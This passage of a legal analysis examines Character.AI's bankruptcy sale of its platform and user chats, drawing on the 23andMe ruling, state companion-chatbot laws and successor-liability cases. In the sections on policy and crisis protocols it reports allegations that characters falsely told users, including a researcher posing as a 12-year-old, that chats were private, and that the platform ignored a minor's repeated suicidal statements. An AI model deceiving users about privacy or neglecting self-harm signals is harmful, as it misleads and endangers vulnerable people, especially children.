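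The appointment does not settle whether the policy prohibits the sale, because a judge can appoint an ombudsman without deciding that question, and a company can agree to one while denying that the law requires it. Character Technologies had told the court in October that it was willing to consent to an ombudsman "under appropriate circumstances".

### The 23andMe sale

The closest precedent is the bankruptcy of 23andMe, a company that tests customers' DNA using saliva samples. It held data on about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in Missouri in March 2025. Hackers had obtained the personal data of about 7 million of them in 2023. Like Character.AI, 23andMe planned to sell its whole business along with the data.

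In June 2025, twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia filed a joint objection to 23andMe's proposed sale. In *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025), their attorneys general wrote that they were "not objectively opposed to any sale" but wanted 23andMe to get each customer's express, informed consent first. They argued that people have inherent rights over their genetic data and that several states' laws explicitly require this consent. Other states objected separately.

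23andMe's auction was more competitive than Character.AI's. Seven bidders took part, and the opening bid was $52 million. The drug company Regeneron initially won with $256 million, but the runner-up, TTAM Research Institute, then offered $305 million and won a final round. TTAM was a nonprofit that Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up to buy the company.

TTAM agreed to adopt 23andMe's existing privacy policy and to always let customers delete their accounts and opt out of research. It also accepted limits on future sales of the business, promised not to share personal information with insurers, and agreed to set up a privacy advisory board and pay for two years of identity-theft monitoring.

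The ombudsman, Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, couldn't conclude with certainty that the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy policies. Nor could he conclude that it would comply with state genetic-privacy laws. He made three alternative recommendations, from the most protective to the least:

- 23andMe should get each customer's express consent before transferring their data.
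- TTAM could take the data but not use it until the customer consented.
- 23andMe should notify customers directly about the sale and their right to delete their data.

He also wanted TTAM to accept a duty not to use data against customers' best interests, and suggested deleting the accounts of people who had not logged in for years or answered emails.

Many of the objecting states settled or stopped actively opposing the sale before or during the hearing. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to oppose it. Judge Brian Walsh of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale on June 27, 2025 (*In re 23andMe Holding Co.*).

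### What the judge decided

Walsh first considered whether state law applied to the sale. 23andMe argued that it didn't, because Section 363(b)(1) mentions other law only in the part about sales that depart from a company's policy. On this view, a sale consistent with the policy wouldn't have to comply with state privacy law.

Walsh rejected this argument. The privacy language adds a restriction for companies with restrictive policies, so satisfying it removes that restriction but doesn't exempt a company from others. He pointed out that on 23andMe's theory, a company with a partly restrictive privacy policy could ignore state law, while one with no policy would have to obey it. He also imagined a state law against selling customer data to convicted identity thieves. If 23andMe were right, a bankrupt company with a loose enough policy could sell to them anyway.

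Walsh was more sympathetic to 23andMe on the question of which policy counts. Richards had argued that different versions might cover different customers, depending on when they signed up, and that the "policy" should include promises elsewhere on the website. Walsh held that only the formal privacy policy in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing counts. The test mainly determines whether the court needs an ombudsman, which judges have to decide quickly. He acknowledged that a company could weaken its policy just before filing, but this would do limited damage because state law would still apply and the judge could appoint an ombudsman anyway.

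23andMe's policy had the same tension as Character.AI's. In earlier versions, the company told customers that it did not sell their individual data without explicit consent, but another passage allowed a transfer in a sale of assets. The company added the word "bankruptcy" to that passage only in 2022. Walsh thought the addition made no real difference, since a bankruptcy sale is still a sale of assets.

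That left the state genetic-privacy laws, which generally require separate express consent before a testing company transfers someone's data. Under the deal, 23andMe would move its assets into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh read the laws as allowing a transfer within a corporate family to keep the business running, and as not regulating who owned the subsidiary. The laws therefore applied, but the sale did not violate them.

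Finally, he declined to require opt-in consent on his own authority, for three reasons. Customers would deal with essentially the same business under the same privacy policy. A consent requirement might make TTAM withdraw. And 23andMe could reach the same result through a Chapter 11 plan, which would need no consent, would lack the new privacy protections, and might cost $20 million more.

Walsh didn't impose Richards's other contested recommendations either. He thought a duty to serve customers' best interests would be impractical because nobody had settled who would interpret or enforce it. The deal therefore included only the new privacy protections that TTAM had agreed to. This is discouraging for the states in the Character.AI case, where the buyer's November contract contained no such duties.

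### How far the ruling helps each side

Walsh's Missouri bankruptcy opinion doesn't bind Judge Shannon in Delaware, though he may find it persuasive. Walsh relied partly on *Integrated Solutions*, a 1997 decision in which the federal appeals court for Delaware and neighbouring states held that a bankruptcy sale did not override a state ban on selling certain legal claims. Shannon has to follow that court, so he may have little choice on the question of state law. The states can therefore argue with some confidence that their privacy laws still apply in bankruptcy, whatever Character.AI's policy allows.

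23andMe also conceded that its argument did not extend to federal laws. So even if Character Technologies revived that argument, COPPA's requirement for parents' permission should still apply.

Walsh's ruling somewhat weakens the states' argument under the statute that requires companies operating in bankruptcy to obey state law. He held that the statute governs how a company runs its business, not how it sells it, even though 23andMe was still operating. If Shannon agrees, the states will have to rely on the *Integrated Solutions* line of cases instead.

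The states' bigger problem is finding a state law that requires consent. Genetic-privacy laws require it for specific transfers, but few if any states have an equivalent for adults' chats with AI characters. The states' general privacy laws mostly exempt data transferred along with a business. Establishing that these laws still apply doesn't help the states much if the laws permit the sale.

Walsh's reading of the policy mostly favours Character Technologies. If Shannon follows it, he will look only at the formal policy of July 1, 2026, and it won't matter that the transfer clause omits the word "bankruptcy". When applying Section 363(b)(1), he would also disregard what the characters told users about privacy. One character told users it wouldn't share anything "unless you give the okay". Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that another wrote "no one can see us"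 to a researcher pretending to be 12. The states could still use these messages as evidence of deception under consumer protection law.

23andMe's policy was clearer, however. In it, the company told customers that their data could be "accessed, sold or transferred" in a sale of assets and that the policy would bind the buyer. Character.AI's transfer clause allows the company only to "disclose certain information" and doesn't bind a buyer. Shannon could follow Walsh's method and still find that Character.AI's policy doesn't permit the sale.

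The two deals also differ in ways that mattered to Walsh. The right-hand column lists the terms of Character.AI's November contract, with the price updated after the auction.

| | 23andMe | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Nonprofit led by the co-founder | New company owned by a venture fund |
| Price | $305 million | $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration |
| Existing privacy policy | Buyer adopts it | Buyer has no duty to follow it |
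| Deletion rights | Buyer keeps them permanently | Buyer has no duty to keep them |
| Employees | Buyer offers jobs to all of them | Most are expected to go to Disney |
| Structure | Transfer to a subsidiary, then sale of the subsidiary | Direct sale to an outside company |

His first reason for refusing to require opt-in consent, that customers would notice little change, is therefore much weaker for Character.AI. The company would also find it harder to use his reasoning about transfers within a corporate family, because its sale is direct. In the 23andMe case, he wrote that a direct sale would "most directly implicate" the consent laws.

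His second reason is at least as strong here. Smirks and Pangs wants an order approving the transfer without further consent, so an opt-in requirement could well end the deal. Character.AI has little cash to look for another buyer. Whether his third reason applies depends on whether the company could afford to complete a Chapter 11 plan, which usually takes months.

Walsh's opinion gives Shannon good grounds to impose conditions on how the buyer uses the chats, but weaker grounds to require every user's consent before the transfer. The opinion also shows what the states might get through negotiation. If Smirks and Pangs agreed to keep the privacy policy and deletion rights, as TTAM did, that would remove one of the best arguments against the sale.

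### Opt-in, opt-out and notice

People who call for users' consent can mean different things. With opt-in consent, the company transfers a user's chats only if she agrees. With an opt-out, it transfers them unless she refuses by a deadline. With notice alone, the company tells her about the sale, and she has only the rights she already had, such as deleting her account.

They differ mainly in what happens to people who don't respond. In the 23andMe case, about 1.9 million customers, or roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the sale hearing. We can't assume that the rest approved of the sale. The states had pointed out that customers might not know about the auction or their right to delete, and that a buyer could later remove that right.

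Two Character.AI users show how much the choice matters. One is an adult who chatted for a month in 2023, deleted the app from his phone and has since changed his email address. The other joined in 2023 at 15 and recently turned 18. Her account would apparently go to the buyer if the company excludes only users under 18 when the sale closes. The table also includes Richards's compromise, in which the buyer receives the data but needs consent to use it.

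| Rule | Inactive user | Former child user |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in before transfer | Chats stay with the seller | Chats stay with the seller unless she agrees as an adult |
| Opt-in before use | Buyer stores the chats but can't use them | Buyer can't use them unless she agrees |
| Opt-out | Chats transfer, probably without his knowledge | Chats transfer unless she refuses in time |
| Notice alone | Chats transfer, probably without his knowledge | Chats transfer unless she deletes her account |

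Notice and an opt-out do almost nothing for the inactive user. The company would email an address he no longer checks and treat his silence as permission. He also may not have accepted the current privacy policy. ConductAtlas' *Policy Change Notification* describes a term under which people agree to changes by continuing to use the service, and he stopped in 2023. Under Walsh's approach, whether he accepted the policy would not affect whether the court needs an ombudsman, but it might still matter in a consumer protection case about what the company promised him.

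An opt-out works better for the 18-year-old, but only if the message reaches her. She may have signed up with a school address that closed when she graduated. If she used a parent's address, the notice might reveal to her parents that she had an account. In most states, people can also cancel contracts they made as minors within a reasonable time after turning 18, so the company can't rely on what she accepted at 15 as safely as on an adult's agreement.

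Opt-in consent lets an adult user decide whether a new company should have what she wrote as a teenager. But if a user joined at 11 and the company collected her chats without the parental permission that COPPA required, her agreement years later wouldn't obviously make that collection lawful.

Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that customers should at least have to opt in to the sale of their data, according to Bot Mutiny. Opt-in consent is the clearest protection before a transfer, but it is hard to arrange in the about three weeks between the hearing and the planned closing. Users who missed the request would also lose their histories on the platform, at least until the company could transfer them.

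Requiring opt-in consent before the buyer uses the chats looks like a better fit. Active users visit Character.AI so often that the buyer could ask them in the app, and most would see the question within days. 23andMe's customers had much less reason to log in, which made a consent campaign slower and more expensive. Smirks and Pangs would lose the use of dormant users' chats, but it doesn't need those to keep the service running. Inactive users would still face the risk of a data breach because the buyer would store their chats, so the order should set a date for deleting chats that nobody has claimed.

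Smirks and Pangs would need to agree to the rule because it would create a new duty, even though the transfer itself could go ahead without consent. The wording of the consent question would also matter a lot, because most people would probably agree to everything if the only alternative were losing a favourite character. Saubestre also expects some users to accept weaker privacy practices in return for incentives. A fair version would ask separately about continuing the service and training new models, and would let users who refused training keep their characters.

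## State chatbot and privacy law after the sale

The attorneys general also object to the sale of the app itself. In a passage of their November objection that Hong quotes, they argue that the platform "cannot be transferred" without the safeguards in state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws. On this argument, excluding every chat from the sale would not be enough.

The claim is probably too strong if taken literally. California's main chatbot law, for instance, regulates whoever runs a chatbot and has no rule about selling one. The claim is easier to defend if the states mean that the buyer must be ready to comply when it takes over. The buyer would have little time to prepare, because the company expects to close the sale around December 31, and new laws in California and New York take effect the next day.

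### What the chatbot laws demand

California's current law has applied since January 1, 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an "operator" is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. Smirks and Pangs would meet that definition as soon as it took over, wherever it had its offices. These are an operator's main duties:

- It must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human.
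- It must not let a chatbot engage with users at all unless it maintains a protocol against suicide and self-harm content. The protocol has to include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and the operator must publish the details.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.
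- From July 1, 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and explains how the operator detects and responds to suicidal thoughts.

A person who suffers an injury from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and at least $1,000 per violation.

The self-harm rule best supports the states' claim. A buyer without a working protocol would have to switch the chatbots off in California until it had one. Character.AI already has some crisis measures, and Giella notes that the company outlined new ones earlier this year. The software would presumably come with the app, but someone has to maintain it, and Disney plans to hire most of the staff.

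The reporting rule has a gap. The first report covers 2026 and must state how many referrals "the operator" issued. Smirks and Pangs will have run the platform for only a day or so that year, so it could arguably report almost none. Character Technologies will have the real figures but will no longer be an operator. Judge Shannon could close this gap by ordering Character Technologies to file its 2026 count before it shuts down, which would place no obligation on the buyer.

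In September 2026 California passed a second law, SB 1119, with much stricter rules for children. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). For app users, operators will mostly rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store sends. Website users will need another check, such as a facial age estimate or an identity document. Under the state's draft regulations, a birthdate that the user types in would not be enough, so the first October condition is close to becoming California law.

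An operator that admits children must also assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, publish a child safety policy, turn off persistent memory by default, and submit to independent audits. The state attorney general can demand an audit report "for cause" but must keep it confidential, according to the legislative digest published by CalMatters (2026). Public prosecutors and children who suffer actual harm can sue.

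An operator that keeps children out must check ages and publish how it does so, but it is exempt from most of the other requirements. Smirks and Pangs isn't getting the under-18 accounts, so running the platform for adults only would cost it less.

Most of the new duties start on July 1, 2027. The law also repeals the existing duties towards known minors, such as the break reminders. If that repeal takes effect in January, California will have few chatbot rules specifically for children during the buyer's first six months.

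New York's new law prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" when a chatbot interacts with someone under 18. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law. The penalties could include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. A buyer that ignored this law could therefore lose some of the data it bought.

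 In all, twelve states have companion-chatbot laws. Those in California, Hawaii and New York already apply, and the other nine take effect during 2027, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a crisis protocol, but the details vary:

- In Washington, operators must stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. Several other states have that rule only for minors.
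- Colorado restricts chatbots from posing as health care providers, dietitians or lawyers, and requires "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age.
- Oregon requires further intervention, based on clinical best practices, when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing crisis resources.

Oregon's rule addresses a situation that allegedly arose on Character.AI. Kentucky's complaint describes a minor who mentioned an intent to kill herself more than 50 times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The platform allegedly never alerted her parents or tried to connect her with help. Showing her the same helpline number each time might satisfy a basic referral rule, but probably not Oregon's.

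### Why the buyer must obey these laws

A free and clear sale removes old claims from the assets, but the new owner must still follow the rules on their use, just as a company that buys a bankrupt firm's trucks must still obey the speed limit. Smirks and Pangs would therefore have to follow the chatbot laws from the day it took over.

Sale orders often include a clause that expressly preserves a government's power to enforce regulatory law against the buyer as the owner or operator after the sale. The states have good reason to want that clause here, because the buyer has asked for an order that adds no obligations it hasn't accepted, and a vague order could lead to an argument about whether existing law counts as one of those obligations.

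State privacy laws would also continue to apply, including the deletion rights that some states give residents. California's privacy law requires a buyer to give consumers prominent notice before materially changing how it uses or shares their data in a way that conflicts with the promises made at collection.

States without a chatbot law can sue under their general consumer protection laws, as Kentucky, which isn't among the twelve states, is doing. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI on similar grounds in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. These cases are harder for a state because it has to persuade a court that the lack of a crisis protocol was unfair or deceptive, whereas under California's law it only has to show that the operator didn't have one.

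### Why the buyer usually escapes the seller's liabilities

Someone who buys only a company's assets doesn't normally take on its liabilities. Courts make exceptions under a doctrine called successor liability, for example when the buyer is really a continuation of the old business. Character.AI would have the same brand, characters and models after the sale, so a plaintiff could at least argue that this exception applies.

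A bankruptcy sale order is meant to block that argument. The Bankruptcy Code allows a sale free and clear of "any interest" in the property if the seller meets one of five conditions, and courts have read "interest" broadly. In the 2003 *Trans World Airlines* case, which Judge Shannon has to follow, the federal appeals court for Delaware held that American Airlines had bought TWA's assets free of employment discrimination claims, over the objection of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Otherwise, people with discrimination claims could have collected in full from the buyer while other creditors of the same rank shared what was left.

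A user injured before the sale closed would therefore have to claim against Character Technologies, which owes more than it can pay, and might recover only a fraction of the claim.

The sale would cause the same problem for Kentucky's lawsuit. Bloomberg Government reports that the state wants civil penalties, the company's profits from the alleged violations, and a permanent injunction. After the sale, the money claims would still be against Character Technologies and its founders, whom Kentucky also sued. But an injunction against a company that no longer runs a chatbot would achieve little, so Kentucky might have to file a new case about the buyer's own conduct.

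Some conduct is hard to place before or after the closing date. Smirks and Pangs would receive models that the seller trained, allegedly on chats it had no right to use, and would then run them every day. A state could call that a new violation by the buyer, and the buyer could answer that the state is restating its old claim. The finding the buyer wants covers "any user interactions" before closing, according to the contract language Rijo quotes. That wording seems to favour the state, because running a model after closing is not a user interaction from before closing, but a court could easily disagree.

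### How General Motors used a 2009 sale order against Texas

General Motors went bankrupt in 2009 and sold most of its assets to a new company that took the same name. Lawyers call the two companies Old GM and New GM. The sale order gave New GM the assets free and clear and protected it from successor liability for what Old GM had done.

In August 2024 Texas sued New GM for collecting data about people's driving and selling it to third parties. Texas alleged that this began in 2011, two years after the sale, and that drivers had not consented. It also described decades of alleged misconduct by Old GM. According to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit*, New GM complained that Texas was using this history to increase the amount New GM might have to pay. New GM asked the New York bankruptcy court that had approved the 2009 sale to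 enforce its sale order.

Texas replied that the bankruptcy court had no power to interfere in a state's case in state court. On October 14, 2025, the bankruptcy court rejected that argument and ruled for New GM. It held that calculating penalties from Old GM's earlier acts was "a form of successor liability", which the sale order barred. Texas had to remove the allegations about Old GM from its complaint.

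The ruling left Texas free to pursue New GM for its own conduct since 2011. New GM's proposed settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which included a five-year ban on disclosing certain driver data, didn't stop Texas either. Texas lost only the use of Old GM's history, but that can be worth a lot of money because a company with a long record of violations usually faces a larger penalty than a first offender.

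If Illinois sued Smirks and Pangs in 2029 because its chatbots encouraged self-harm, the state would want to tell the court that characters on the same platform had allegedly been doing this since at least 2024. Under a sale order like GM's, the buyer could ask Judge Shannon's court to make Illinois remove that allegation, and then present itself as a company with a clean record.

Illinois would have a better reply than Texas did. The New York court found that Texas had not shown that Old GM's knowledge should count as New GM's. Illinois could argue that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, itself knew about the problem, because the states' October notice described the platform's alleged safety failures in detail a month before the company signed its contract. A judge might let Illinois use the history to show what the buyer knew, even if Illinois couldn't use it to increase the penalty.

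The New York decision doesn't bind a Delaware court, and much depends on the wording of each order, so the states have a reason to argue about the wording now. White and Williams point out that a regulator that never heard about a problem before the sale might later object that it had no notice. The 42 attorneys general can hardly make that objection. They could ask for a sentence in the order allowing evidence from before the sale to show what the buyer knew, which would affect the buyer only if it later broke the law.

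### What a court-ordered condition would add

The buyer has to obey state law anyway, and the states' reasons for also seeking conditions vary by condition. The table compares the October conditions with the companion-chatbot laws that apply now or will apply in 2027.

| October condition | Covered by companion-chatbot laws? | What a sale order could add |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable age checks | In a few states, including California and Colorado | The same check for users elsewhere |
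| Limits on minors' open-ended chats | Partly; most of the laws limit harmful content | A firm ban on such chats |
| No characters posing as professionals | In several states | One rule for all professions and states |
| Crisis safeguards | In all twelve states | Cover for everyone else |
| No misleading users about safety or being human | Disclosure of AI in all twelve states | Cover elsewhere, and a rule on safety claims |
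| Privacy programme, advertising opt-outs, consent to training, deletion before the sale | Mostly not | Nearly all of the protection |

The data conditions would add the most to existing state law, because the chatbot laws mainly deal with what chatbots do in conversation. State privacy laws protect chat data to some extent, but many states don't have a broad privacy law.

The safety conditions would mostly extend protections to more people. Only about three in ten Americans live in the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws. Of the 41 states that signed the November objection, only ten have such a law, so most of the attorneys general invoking these laws come from states without one. Some of those states, including Illinois, Nevada and Utah, have narrower laws about mental health chatbots. California's law doesn't require the buyer to run one version of the app nationwide, but the buyer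 may do so because it is simpler, and then a teenager in Ohio would benefit from California's rules.

Judge Shannon could also borrow the wording of an existing law, since "crisis safeguards" is too vague to enforce as it stands. An order could require the buyer to apply the suicide protocol that California law requires to every user in the United States. The buyer has to build that protocol for Californians anyway, so extending it to other users should cost fairly little.

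The GM case suggests that such a condition could last. If a bankruptcy court can enforce a sale order in a buyer's favor sixteen years later, it can also enforce one against a buyer, and it could hold the buyer in contempt for breaking a clear term. The court wouldn't look for violations itself, so someone would still have to monitor the platform. Requiring the buyer to send the states a short compliance report every six months would help.

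A condition in the sale order might also survive a change in the law. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and Congress could override state laws. If the order required the buyer only to "comply with applicable law", the buyer would have fewer duties if those laws were overridden. A duty spelled out in the order would be more likely to remain in force, especially if the buyer had agreed to it.

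### The case against using the sale to regulate

In a sale, a bankruptcy judge mainly decides whether the deal is good for creditors and whether the process was fair. Such a judge has no staff to test chatbots and no particular expertise in child safety. Legislatures in twelve states have debated how these products should work and reached different conclusions. If Judge Shannon applied California's rules to users in Texas, he would be imposing rules that Texas lawmakers hadn't chosen.

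The Bankruptcy Code gives this view some support. Congress wrote a procedure for customers' personal data, with an ombudsman and a hearing, but nothing similar for product safety. A buyer could reasonably infer that Congress meant to leave product safety to regulators. Conditions would also bind only this buyer, while rival chatbot companies would face only the general law. That seems unfair if the aim is to make companion chatbots as a whole safer.

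Even Jones, who wants the court to pause the sale, finds it understandable that the court would want to maximise the value of the assets "before they degrade". Bidders pay less for a business if they don't know what duties will come with it, and some may not bid at all. If that happened regularly, failing AI companies would have more trouble finding buyers, and more of them would shut down with their users' data still on the servers.

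It is hard to tell how much conditions would deter bidders in this case. At least two companies bid for the platform after 40 attorneys general had published their list. But Smirks and Pangs bid under a contract that lets it withdraw if the judge imposes a duty it doesn't want, so its bid doesn't show that it would accept the states' conditions.

The objection is weakest for conditions that repeat laws the buyer must follow anyway. A company that plans to obey California's suicide protocol loses little by promising the court that it will, though it would face faster enforcement if it failed. The objection is much stronger for a nationwide ban on minors' open-ended chats, which goes beyond what most states require and would keep the buyer out of a market that its competitors could still enter. The states will probably need the buyer's agreement to get that ban.
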